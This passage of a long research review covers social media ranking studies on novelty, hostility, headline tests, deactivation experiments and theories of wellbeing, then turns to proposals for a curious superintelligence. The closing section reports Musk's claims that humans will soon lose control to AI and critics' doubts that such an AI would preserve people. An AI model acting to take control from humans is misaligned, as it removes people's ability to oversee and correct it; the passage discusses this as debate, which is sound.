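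In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) counted emotional words in replies from the same Twitter data to explain why true and false rumours spread differently. False rumours spread more widely than true ones when the replies expressed anger, trust or anticipation. The pattern was reversed, but weaker, for surprise, which counts somewhat against novelty as the explanation. However, their model treats surprise as the opposite of anticipation, so the two findings are not independent. People also write replies after a rumour has started to spread, so the spread may have influenced the words they used.

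For a recommender system, though, it may not matter why people retweet. If false claims tend to be more novel than true ones, a system that promotes novel posts will promote more false claims, even if novelty has no effect on readers. Suppose 10% of posts are false, and that 40% of false posts are highly novel compared with 20% of true ones. If the system showed only highly novel posts, about 18% of them would be false, nearly double the original share.

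Rewarding novelty could do harm in two ways. Surprising posts might harm the people who read them, or a search for surprising posts might turn up more harmful ones. The Twitter data give some support to the second possibility but can't establish the first. The serendipity rewards that engineers have tested would not necessarily prevent the second, since they measure whether users respond well to a surprise, not whether the surprise is true.

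### Headlines for the same story

Experiments on headlines avoid some of these problems, because they change the wording but not the story. Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, routinely showed different visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 2.8 million clicks in total.

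In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 139 of every 10,000 views led to a click, so one more negative word would add about three clicks. The effect is small for any one reader, but a site that tests every headline would gradually shift toward more negative ones.

Negativity is broader than hostility, and the results for particular emotions don't single out hostility. Words expressing sadness raised clicks, while words expressing anger had no clear effect. Words expressing fear lowered clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction, as did moral language. In a more exploratory analysis, headlines that combined emotions into outrage or disapproval did get more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking, because other people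 can see shares but not clicks. If so, a feed that rewards shares and replies will favour hostility more than one that rewards clicks.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, also used Upworthy's tests. They studied "curiosity gap" headlines, which withhold an article's main point, such as "You'll never guess what this mayor did with an empty school" instead of "Mayor turns empty school into flats". Across 8,977 tests, a more concrete headline got more clicks when the competing headlines were very vague, and a vaguer one got more clicks when they were very concrete. This resembles the Wundt curve, and it suggests that a headline can hold attention through curiosity without any hostility.

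Upworthy's headlines also drew fewer clicks in its later years. Robertson and colleagues think the style may have worked best while it was new to readers. Other things, such as the competition, also changed over those years, so the decline doesn't prove this.

The data behind both studies have a flaw. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* reports that the site probably did not assign headlines to visitors at random in up to 7,004 tests (22% of the total) between June 2013 and January 2014. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) explains that the site seems to have stored one version of a page and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, then stored another. Two headlines in the same test may therefore have reached people at different times of day. Robertson and colleagues published before this explanation appeared, and their data cover the whole affected period. The fault would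 make individual comparisons less reliable, but it would make visitors falsely appear to prefer negative words only if negative headlines happened to run when visitors were more likely to click.

### Five rankings on three platforms

None of these studies changed a person's feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. It tested five new rankings, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. Two of the five come closer than any other large field experiment to testing surprise and interest.

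The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent posts to the researchers' server before displaying them. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of five changes:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content down.
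- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with others that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted reports from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, matched to topics the user already saw.

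For *Challenging Stereotypes*, the language model GPT-4o looked for posts that contradicted political expectations. Its instructions included examples such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California and a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African-Americans. The system also used posts that a user would probably disagree with from sources the user usually agreed with, and the reverse. For *Diverse Approval*, a smaller model scored each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and a post needed at least 3 for each. The researchers did not systematically check those scores against people's opinions.

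The table shows the effects in standard deviations. "Experience" combines questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. Wellbeing comes from five questions about how cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life people had felt. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the feed | Affective polarization | Experience | Wellbeing |
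|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

As planned, the researchers combined the five groups, and found that the new rankings made people slightly less polarized. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, though on its own that change narrowly missed statistical significance. People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. There was no detectable change in their wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which even *Add News* did not improve.

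The effect on time spent varied by platform, as the next table shows in active minutes a day. People averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit, counting only time on computers with the extension.

| Change to the feed | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
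| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five combined | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The rise on X surprised the researchers, who can't explain it. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X's own feed had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. That wouldn't explain why *Diverse Approval* cut the time people spent on X by about a sixth.

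### Surprise without hostility

The most direct evidence on whether surprising posts harm their readers comes from *Challenging Stereotypes*. The margin of error for its effect on affective polarization runs from a fall of about 0.06 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.02. So if surprising political posts of this kind make people dislike their opponents more, the average effect over a few months is probably tiny.

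This result applies only to surprising posts that had passed several filters. The system rejected posts that GPT-4o judged to be outrage-bait, conspiratorial, very pessimistic or strongly partisan, and it alternated between liberal and conservative posts. The designers evidently didn't expect selecting for surprise to keep such material out by itself. The experiment is therefore some evidence that reading surprising posts isn't harmful, but it didn't test a system that searches for surprise without filters.

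People did report worse experiences with the surprising posts. Stray and colleagues suggest that reading things that contradict one's beliefs can be unpleasant. They also note that the posts came from accounts people didn't follow and replaced ones they might have valued. But *Diverse Approval* also replaced political posts with political posts by strangers, partly from the same list of sources, and people's experience hardly changed. Judging by the published margins, the difference of 0.054 SD between the two groups is probably larger than chance would usually produce. So the worse experiences are probably not explained entirely by the posts being political and coming from strangers. Surprise may have contributed, but it isn't necessary for a bad experience, since *Add News* had just as large an effect without selecting for surprise.

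With *Challenging Stereotypes*, participants also liked, shared or otherwise reacted to about 0.8 more posts a day on X, from an average of about two. This was the largest rise in any group. With *Diverse Approval*, they reacted to about 0.5 fewer. A company that judged the two by engagement on X would choose the surprising posts, even though people reported a worse experience with them. Similarly, Twitter's algorithm promoted political tweets even though users preferred others. However, the experience questions covered all three platforms, so the bad experiences may not have happened on X.

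The evidence that hostility does more harm than surprise is weaker than it looks in the polarization column. Demoting toxic posts had a statistically significant effect and adding surprising ones did not, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The estimates differ by 0.022 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.05 SD. Even the largest difference, between *Add News* and *Diverse Approval*, is within that margin. Stafford quotes the researchers as saying they lack the statistical power to tell the rankings apart.

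Comparing the two bridging rankings is the cleanest test of hostility's effect, because both reordered the same posts and neither added any. The estimated fall in polarization was almost three times as large for the ranking that also demoted toxic content, though this difference too could be due to chance. The result agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, which moved hostile posts down the feed.

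Some features of the study probably made its effects smaller. The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. GPT-4o also judged what would surprise Americans in general, not each participant. And someone who has spent months reading about Republicans who support abortion rights may no longer find them surprising. The sample leaned Democratic, and only about half of the participants completed a follow-up survey, although dropout rates were similar across groups.

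### A feed that people found insightful

People can judge a feed interesting and still learn less from it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) describes how Jason Burton and colleagues tested this with Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative. First, 500 people upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts that argued about six political and social topics. The researchers used these votes to rank the posts. Then 1,000 other people stated their beliefs on the topics before and after reading feeds of three posts.

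The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random
- by the total number of votes, up or down
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides
- by how much each post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

Ranking by engagement from the reader's own side (personalized engagement) produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs of the five methods, yet participants rated those feeds as more insightful. Ranking by approval from both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Ranking by expected accuracy made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

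This matters for any system that optimizes for what people find interesting, since a post can seem insightful simply because it supports what the reader already thinks. It also makes it harder to tell whether novelty or hostility does the harm. The most harmful ranking selected for agreement within a group, not directly for novelty or hostility, though it may have brought in some hostility as a result. The experiment measured beliefs right after people had read a few posts, so the changes may not last.

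### An experiment that would separate them

To separate novelty from hostility, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other constant. They could randomly assign people to four feeds, each with the same number of inserted posts:

| | Not hostile | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A | B |
| Surprising | C | D |

All the inserted posts would be true, cover the same mix of topics and come from accounts the user didn't follow. A language model could rate hostility, as in earlier experiments. The researchers would have to measure surprise separately for each user, by comparing each post with what the user had recently read and sometimes asking what they had expected. They would need to repeat these measurements every few weeks, because surprises wear off.

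If each letter stands for a group's average change in warmth towards the other party, then

effect of surprise = [ (C − A) + (D − B) ] / 2

effect of hostility = [ (B − A) + (D − C) ] / 2

Suppose A and C are both 0 degrees and B and D are both −2. Surprise then has no effect, and hostility does all the harm. But if D were −4, the average effect of surprise would be −1, even though surprise made a difference only in hostile posts. Someone who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that friendly surprises make people colder towards their opponents. The researchers would therefore also need to calculate the interaction, (D − B) − (C − A), which is −2 here.

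With the precision that Stray and colleagues achieved, the study would need roughly 10,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.03 SD, and about 40,000 to detect an interaction of the same size. It would also have to show some participants extra hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues did this for a week, but an ethics board might hesitate to allow it for six months.

Even a clear result would apply only to posts that researchers had chosen. To find out what kinds of posts a recommender picks when it rewards novelty, they would need to build one that rewards surprise alone and another that rewards surprise but penalizes hostility, and have both choose from the same millions of posts. Independent checkers would then count the false and hostile posts without knowing which system had picked them. The researchers could do this with stored posts before changing anyone's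 feed.

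## Whether people end up worse off, and by what measure

A feed could spread hostility or make its users unhappy without doing both, so some researchers have studied wellbeing directly. They usually pay some people, chosen at random, to stay off a platform, and ask how they feel a few weeks later.

### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and became less polarized. Their self-reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and valued access to it less.

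*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election as part of the project with Meta that also tested chronological feeds. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. About a quarter stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks off. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

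Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result does not meet the study's significance threshold after correcting for the 61 outcomes that the wider project examined.

These effects are small and would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much good and leaving Instagram about 15%. The average change is like 4 people in 100 changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

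Some groups may have gained more. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, and people over 35 benefited more than younger people from leaving Facebook. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

In seven earlier experiments, people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effects were all improvements, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The largest, 0.47 SD, came from only 140 people. Small studies often produce exaggerated estimates, and the 2025 results are probably closer to the truth for the people they cover. But fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the experiment, and anyone who would have missed the platform badly could refuse the $25 a week. Participants knew they had left, which may have influenced their answers. The comparison group also left for a week, which reduced this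 problem but didn't remove it.

### Why leaving a platform doesn't test its ranking

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also notifications, advertisements, local groups and contact with friends on the site. A deactivation experiment measures the combined effect of losing them all. If contact with friends on Facebook raised people's mood by 0.05 standard deviations (SD) and the ranking lowered it by 0.11 SD, leaving would improve mood by 0.06 SD. The result would be the same if the ranking had no effect and the notifications lowered mood by 0.11 SD instead.

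People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones and found that leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, of which all but about 9 went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube each gained a few minutes. Several of these apps also ranked content by predicted engagement, so the experiment largely compared one ranked feed with a mixture of others.

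Experiments that changed only the ranking of posts have found no clear effect on wellbeing. These include Gauthier and colleagues' study, which switched X's algorithm on or off, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But a study the size of Gauthier and colleagues' could easily miss an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. The contents of a feed can affect wellbeing, since hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse.

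There is also evidence that Facebook harmed students before it had a news feed. Facebook reached different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and economists used these differences in timing to estimate its effect. Allcott and colleagues report that students' mental health fell by 0.085 standard deviations. Engagement-based ranking can't have caused this, so the harm probably came from being on the network, or from being off it when everyone else had joined.

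### Wishing that everyone would leave

The arrival of Facebook changed life on a whole campus, whereas the deactivation experiments took individuals off a platform while most of their friends stayed on it. If people dislike being the only one missing, quitting a platform alone will feel worse than living in a world without it.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this difference among more than 1,000 American college students. The students named the payment they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers then drew a price at random and offered it only to students whose answers implied they would accept, so a student who exaggerated could miss an offer worth taking. Students also put a price on leaving while others at their university were invited to leave too, and on having all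 participating students leave together. The table gives the averages for current users.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| Leaving when others are invited to leave | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participating students leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give the app up alone, but would have paid $24 for the whole group to lose it. About 90% of users valued their own access, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred their campus without the platform. Students without an account disliked its presence more, and including them raises the average amount students would pay for everyone to leave to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

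The two prices don't contradict each other. Set the wellbeing of an average TikTok user in a world without TikTok at 100, measured in dollars. Since this student would pay $24 to get to that world, using TikTok along with everyone else must be worth 76. Since the student needs $55 to leave alone, being the only one without it must be worth 21. Both staying on TikTok and wanting it gone are then perfectly sensible:

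nobody uses it: 100

everybody uses it: 76

everybody else uses it: 21

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. They asked users who wished the platform didn't exist why they stayed. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave as their main reason.

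Economists usually infer benefit from choice. If someone won't give up a product for less than $55, they conclude it is worth at least $55 to that person. This assumes that people who don't use the product lose nothing when others do. In the example, the $55 is the difference between 76 for a user and 21 for a non-user, and most of that difference exists because TikTok made non-users worse off. A platform could even raise the $55 by making life worse for non-users, without improving anything for its users.

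This weakens much of the evidence from engineers who reward surprise, because they treat return visits as a sign that people aren't disappointed. Some of the students were disappointed but stayed anyway. The problem is less severe for services that people use mainly on their own, such as film or shopping sites, because people who don't open them aren't left out of conversations.

The prices have weaknesses. The researchers promised to carry out the group deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. According to an earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), participants thought this was about 45% likely for Instagram, so some may have answered carelessly. However, those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world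 without the platform, although 60% would have paid for a group break. Perhaps some students wanted a four-week break more than they wanted TikTok to disappear. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without the platform.

Students might also have been expressing disapproval of technology in general. The researchers checked this by repeating the exercise with map apps, and only 5% of people wished those didn't exist. But few people mind their friends using map apps, so the check doesn't fully rule out that students disliked watching other people scroll.

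Fear of missing out comes from the presence of friends and would exist even on a chronological feed. A stream of new things may add to it, because there is always something recent that everyone else has seen. The 2023 draft includes one finding about novelty itself, from an online survey in which 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The question was hypothetical and only about phones, but the result shows that people can keep buying the newest thing while wishing that new things came more slowly.

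### Switching videos to escape boredom

People who are bored with a video can switch to another in search of something newer. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reports seven experiments on whether switching relieves boredom. These experiments come closer than any others in this literature to testing whether pursuing novelty is self-defeating.

The psychologists first confirmed that boredom makes people switch videos. They gave 140 American adults ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten minutes with a set of interesting ones. The typical participant skipped eight times during the dull set and four times during the interesting set.

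They then asked students to imagine watching videos with and without the freedom to switch. Students expected to be less bored if they could switch, and 81% said they would choose to have the option. In later experiments, other people actually watched videos or read articles under both conditions, in random order. In one condition they stayed with a single video or article, and in the other they could switch whenever they liked. The table shows average boredom on a scale from 1 to 7.

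| Experiment | Participants | Without switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined viewing | 231 students | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Between short videos | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Within one long video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| On YouTube | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Between articles | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Between short videos | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Students had predicted that switching would relieve boredom, but in all three tests with students it increased boredom slightly, by 0.16 to 0.25 SD. Switching between and within the supplied videos also made viewing less satisfying, absorbing and meaningful. These three differences disappeared on YouTube, where students watched what they liked.

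Among older and more varied adults, there was no overall difference in boredom between the two conditions. People were more bored in whichever condition came second. In the video experiment, people who started with the single video rated their boredom at 2.04, then at 2.51 when they could switch. Those who started by switching went from 2.30 to 2.69 with the single video. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that sampling many videos raised people's expectations, so having to watch just one afterwards felt like a restriction. People who had been free to switch did report a stronger sense that they were missing other videos. A simpler explanation is that people get more bored the longer an experiment lasts, although the researchers had seen no such increase when they piloted the videos.

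The experiments are better evidence about restlessness than about novel content. In most of them, the researchers chose equally interesting videos, so switching could never lead to a better one, whereas a recommender is meant to find better ones. Switching could lead to a better video in the YouTube test, and the harm was smallest there. That comparison was still slightly uneven, because students in the single-video condition could take as long as they liked to pick a video before the ten minutes began.

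Still, the results fit Schmidhuber's idea that interest comes from discovering patterns, since some patterns take time to find. Someone who stops watching a documentary about glaciers after forty seconds has been introduced to an unfamiliar subject but has learned almost nothing about it. A recommender that treats each skip as a request for something different would keep offering new subjects, and the viewer could keep leaving before learning much about any of them.

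The imagined viewing also shows a problem with ranking by stated preference, because most students' stated preference would have given them the more boring ten minutes. People's choices and stated preferences can't replace asking them how it went.

### Asking people during the day

Experience sampling does this by sending people short surveys at random moments, so they don't have to recall their feelings weeks later. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) draws on 6,218 responses from 252 American Twitter users surveyed five times a day for a week in 2021. Each survey asked whether people had used Twitter in the past half hour, what they had done there and how they now felt.

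After using Twitter, people reported lower wellbeing, more outrage and greater affective polarization, but also a stronger sense of belonging to a community. Most of these differences appeared within the same person at different times, so they don't simply reflect unhappy people using Twitter more. Passive use was associated with lower wellbeing, social use with more belonging, and looking for information with more outrage. Tam and Inzlicht add that Twitter use in this study was associated with increased boredom.

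The effects on wellbeing were about as large as the effects of social interactions. They aren't directly comparable with the 0.06 SD effect on mood over several weeks, even though they sound worse, because a bad half hour can pass without changing someone's mood over the month. The design also can't show that Twitter caused the change. The researchers adjusted for how people had felt at the previous survey, a few hours earlier, but an earthquake or a row at work in between could have both lowered someone's mood and led them to use Twitter. The researchers also abandoned their preregistered hypotheses, so the findings are exploratory.

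Taken at face value, the study describes an activity that leaves people angrier and less happy, but also less alone. The toxicity filter had similarly mixed effects in the opposite direction, since people who saw fewer hostile posts became lonelier. Whether these effects are good on balance depends on how much belonging matters.

### The dispute over teenagers

Much of the public debate is about people too young to have taken part in these experiments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenage girls, while another psychologist, Candice Odgers, doubts that the evidence supports this. Neither side disputes that young people's distress has grown. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a standard measure of it worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. In the 2025 deactivation study, leaving Instagram produced an improvement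 about 17% as large in people of that age. Allcott and colleagues warn against treating this as the share of the increase that Instagram caused, because five weeks without an app can't reproduce the effects of a whole generation adopting it.

Recent studies of younger adolescents disagree. A 2025 study of nearly 12,000 American children by Nagata and colleagues found that when a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Symptoms did not predict later use, which counts against the idea that depressive symptoms lead children to use social media more. A University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later symptoms of anxiety or depression.

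Both studies observed children without intervening, a method that Allcott and colleagues found unreliable for this kind of question. They used their own data to compare the experimental results with what the usual observational methods would have shown, including methods that follow the same people over time. The observational results were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their participants were adults, but the problem is no easier to avoid when studying children.

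Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. If young people are caught in a trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues describe, a ban should help them more than leaving individually would, because fewer of their friends would still be on the platforms. The ban could therefore be worthwhile even if a deactivation experiment found only a small benefit.

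The ban is harder to evaluate than an experiment. It applied everywhere in the country on the same day, so researchers have to compare Australian children with slightly older ones or with children abroad, whose lives may differ for other reasons. Some children will get round it, and some videos can be watched without an account. The ban also leaves the feed unchanged for 16-year-olds with accounts. For younger children it removes everything that comes with an account, so even a large improvement in their mental health wouldn't show whether engagement-based ranking had been harming them.

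### A life full of interest

Nearly all of these studies measure wellbeing by how good people feel. Someone who quits an app and becomes slightly happier counts as better off, even if their days have become duller. People who value novelty for its own sake may reject that standard.

Psychologists have usually described a good life as either happy, with plenty of pleasure and satisfaction, or meaningful, with purpose. Oishi and Westgate argue in *How to live a psychologically rich life* that many lives fit neither description. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), they propose a third kind of good life, full of varied, interesting experiences that "challenge you, change your perspective and satisfy your curiosity", as Westgate puts it in the University of Florida's *Psychologists introduce third path to a ‘good life’*.

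A student on a year abroad, for example, may be homesick for months and achieve nothing important, yet come back seeing their own country differently. The year might count as a loss if measured by a questionnaire about mood.

In a nine-country survey that Oishi and others published in 2020, only roughly 7% to 17% of participants chose a psychologically rich life over a happy or a meaningful one. Participants could choose only one, so these figures understate how many want some richness. The same researchers asked Americans and Koreans what they most regretted and how their lives would have differed without it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

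These surveys show what people value, which may differ from what is good for them. The philosopher Lorraine Besser, who has worked with Oishi, makes the stronger claim that interesting experiences are good in themselves, whether or not they are pleasant or serve a purpose. For Besser, what makes an experience interesting is how a person's mind engages with it, by raising questions, making connections and prompting new thoughts and feelings. The same person can be bored by a firework display and interested by a walk down a familiar street, depending on how much attention they pay to each.

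The case for this view rests largely on examples. Many people finish a bleak novel or a disturbing film without enjoying it, and don't regret the time they spent. Someone who measures well-being by pleasure can answer that they did enjoy it in a broader sense, or that it will bring them pleasure later by giving them something to think about. Besser's position seems more natural when there is no such benefit. For example, a dying person may want to learn how a long trial ended, even though the knowledge can't be useful and the verdict may be upsetting.

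### Two objections to richness

A psychologically rich life can be a miserable one. Someone who has survived a war, a bankruptcy and two emigrations has had plenty of varied, perspective-changing experiences and may wish none of them had happened. If richness were all that mattered, a friend who could have spared this person the bankruptcy would have had no reason to. Oishi and Westgate avoid this conclusion because they treat richness as one part of a good life, alongside happiness and meaning, and Besser likewise treats the interesting as one good among several. But neither view specifies how much misery a given amount of interest is worth, which someone designing a feed, or anything else that must trade one for the other, would need to know.

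A stream of novel clips also probably doesn't make a life rich. In one evening a viewer might watch a lava flow, a wedding dance, a chess trap and a man restoring an old axe, and by bedtime have forgotten all four, with their view of the world unchanged. Oishi and Westgate's definition requires the experiences to change a person's perspective, and Besser requires the person's mind to be active. A recommender's novelty score measures neither, because it is fixed as soon as the clip appears on the screen, before the viewer has responded to it.

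A score based on Bayesian surprise would be a closer measure of richness but still an imperfect one, because learning an unknown actor's name changes a person's beliefs without changing their outlook.

Tam and Inzlicht's student experiments partly support the doubt. Students who could jump between interesting documentaries found the experience less absorbing and less meaningful than watching one of them. But some clips do change people. A teenager in a small town might discover from a video that there are others like them, or that people study volcanoes for a living. A study of mood would not detect such changes, or the broader tastes that some MovieLens users reported.

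### One viewer, several verdicts

Philosophers use "welfare" to mean what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that it consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them.

Whether an hour of short videos leaves someone worse off depends on which theory of well-being we use. Suppose a viewer spends an hour on them every evening and feels slightly worse afterwards. They wouldn't give up the app if others kept it, but they wish nobody had it. About once a month, a video changes how they think about something.

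| What welfare consists of | Verdict on the hour |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and the absence of pain | Slightly bad, because the viewer feels worse |
| Getting what one chooses, given what others do | Good, because the viewer keeps choosing it |
| Living in the situation one prefers overall | Bad, because the viewer would prefer a world without the app |
| A list of goods such as knowledge and friendship | Depends on what the viewer learns and whom they would otherwise see |
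| Interest and psychological richness, among other goods | Possibly good, if one change of outlook is worth thirty dull hours |

The two desire-based verdicts conflict because they compare the hour with different alternatives. The students' two prices, $55 and $24, differ for the same reason, and the students meant both. Most desire theorists would add that the viewer's wants count only if they are well informed. That would rule out some choices based on false predictions, such as the students' choice to switch because they believed it would relieve boredom.

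The first deactivation experiment had mixed results on the objective list. People who left Facebook saw more of their friends and families but knew less about the news. Whether the four weeks count as a gain or a loss can depend on whether someone cares more about friendship or an informed public, even among people who accept the same results.

The last row has the least evidence. The large deactivation study measured happiness, depression and anxiety, so its results don't show whether people's lives became more or less interesting. Researchers could find out fairly easily in the next such experiment by asking both groups each week for something they had seen or done that changed their mind. Six months later, they could ask which of these people remembered. If those who stayed on the platform remembered more, and still thought it mattered, that would be a real benefit to weigh against the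 0.06 SD. If they remembered nothing, even someone who shares Besser's view would have little reason to defend the feed.

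## An AI that values the interesting for its own sake: hopes and objections

Besser considers the interesting one of several things that make a human life good. Elon Musk has proposed making curiosity a central goal of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expects such an AI to look after humanity because people are interesting. Schmidhuber, who equates interest with progress in learning, has expressed a similar hope. Critics doubt that a curious AI would preserve humanity, or that people would enjoy living under its control.

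### The hope

Musk made the proposal in July 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports that Musk told listeners the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk as preferring curiosity to an explicit moral code because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program.

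Musk added to the idea in a January 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), saying that an AI should care about truth, curiosity and beauty. He said curiosity would lead it to foster humanity, and a sense of beauty would make the future great.

Musk gave a fuller version in 2026 to Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious and has to exist, so it would want intelligence to spread. It would also want to see where humanity goes. Killing everyone would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and would lose everything humanity might have become. He described these outcomes as probabilities, not certainties.

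Musk does not expect people to be able to restrain such an AI by force. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees could not be in charge of us. By October, in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that 钛媒体 published in a Chinese version as *马斯克最新访谈*, he was predicting that a curious AI would support humanity to see what it becomes. In the same interview, however, he said that an AI millions of times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them and would leave them alone, as people leave chimpanzees in the forest.

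Schmidhuber's version is older. It is summed up in the headline of a 2017 interview in The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. *Taking the AI's Perspective* describes the reasoning. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reject the argument. The argument is that good scientific theories are simple, and people often find simplicity beautiful, so an AI that wanted simple explanations for everything it observed would value science and art and have a reason to protect the creatures that produce them.

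Both versions rely on the same four claims:

1. The AI values what is interesting for its own sake.
2. Human beings are among the most interesting things it could have.
3. It preserves what interests it.
4. Being preserved is good for people.

Musk argues mainly for the claim that people are interesting, and says much less about how an interested AI would treat them.

### More interesting than rocks

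Musk usually compares Earth with Mars, which he likes but calls boring because it is mostly rocks. Patel objected that people may not be the most interesting arrangement of atoms. An AI able to rearrange those atoms could make something else from them, so it wouldn't have to choose between people and rocks.

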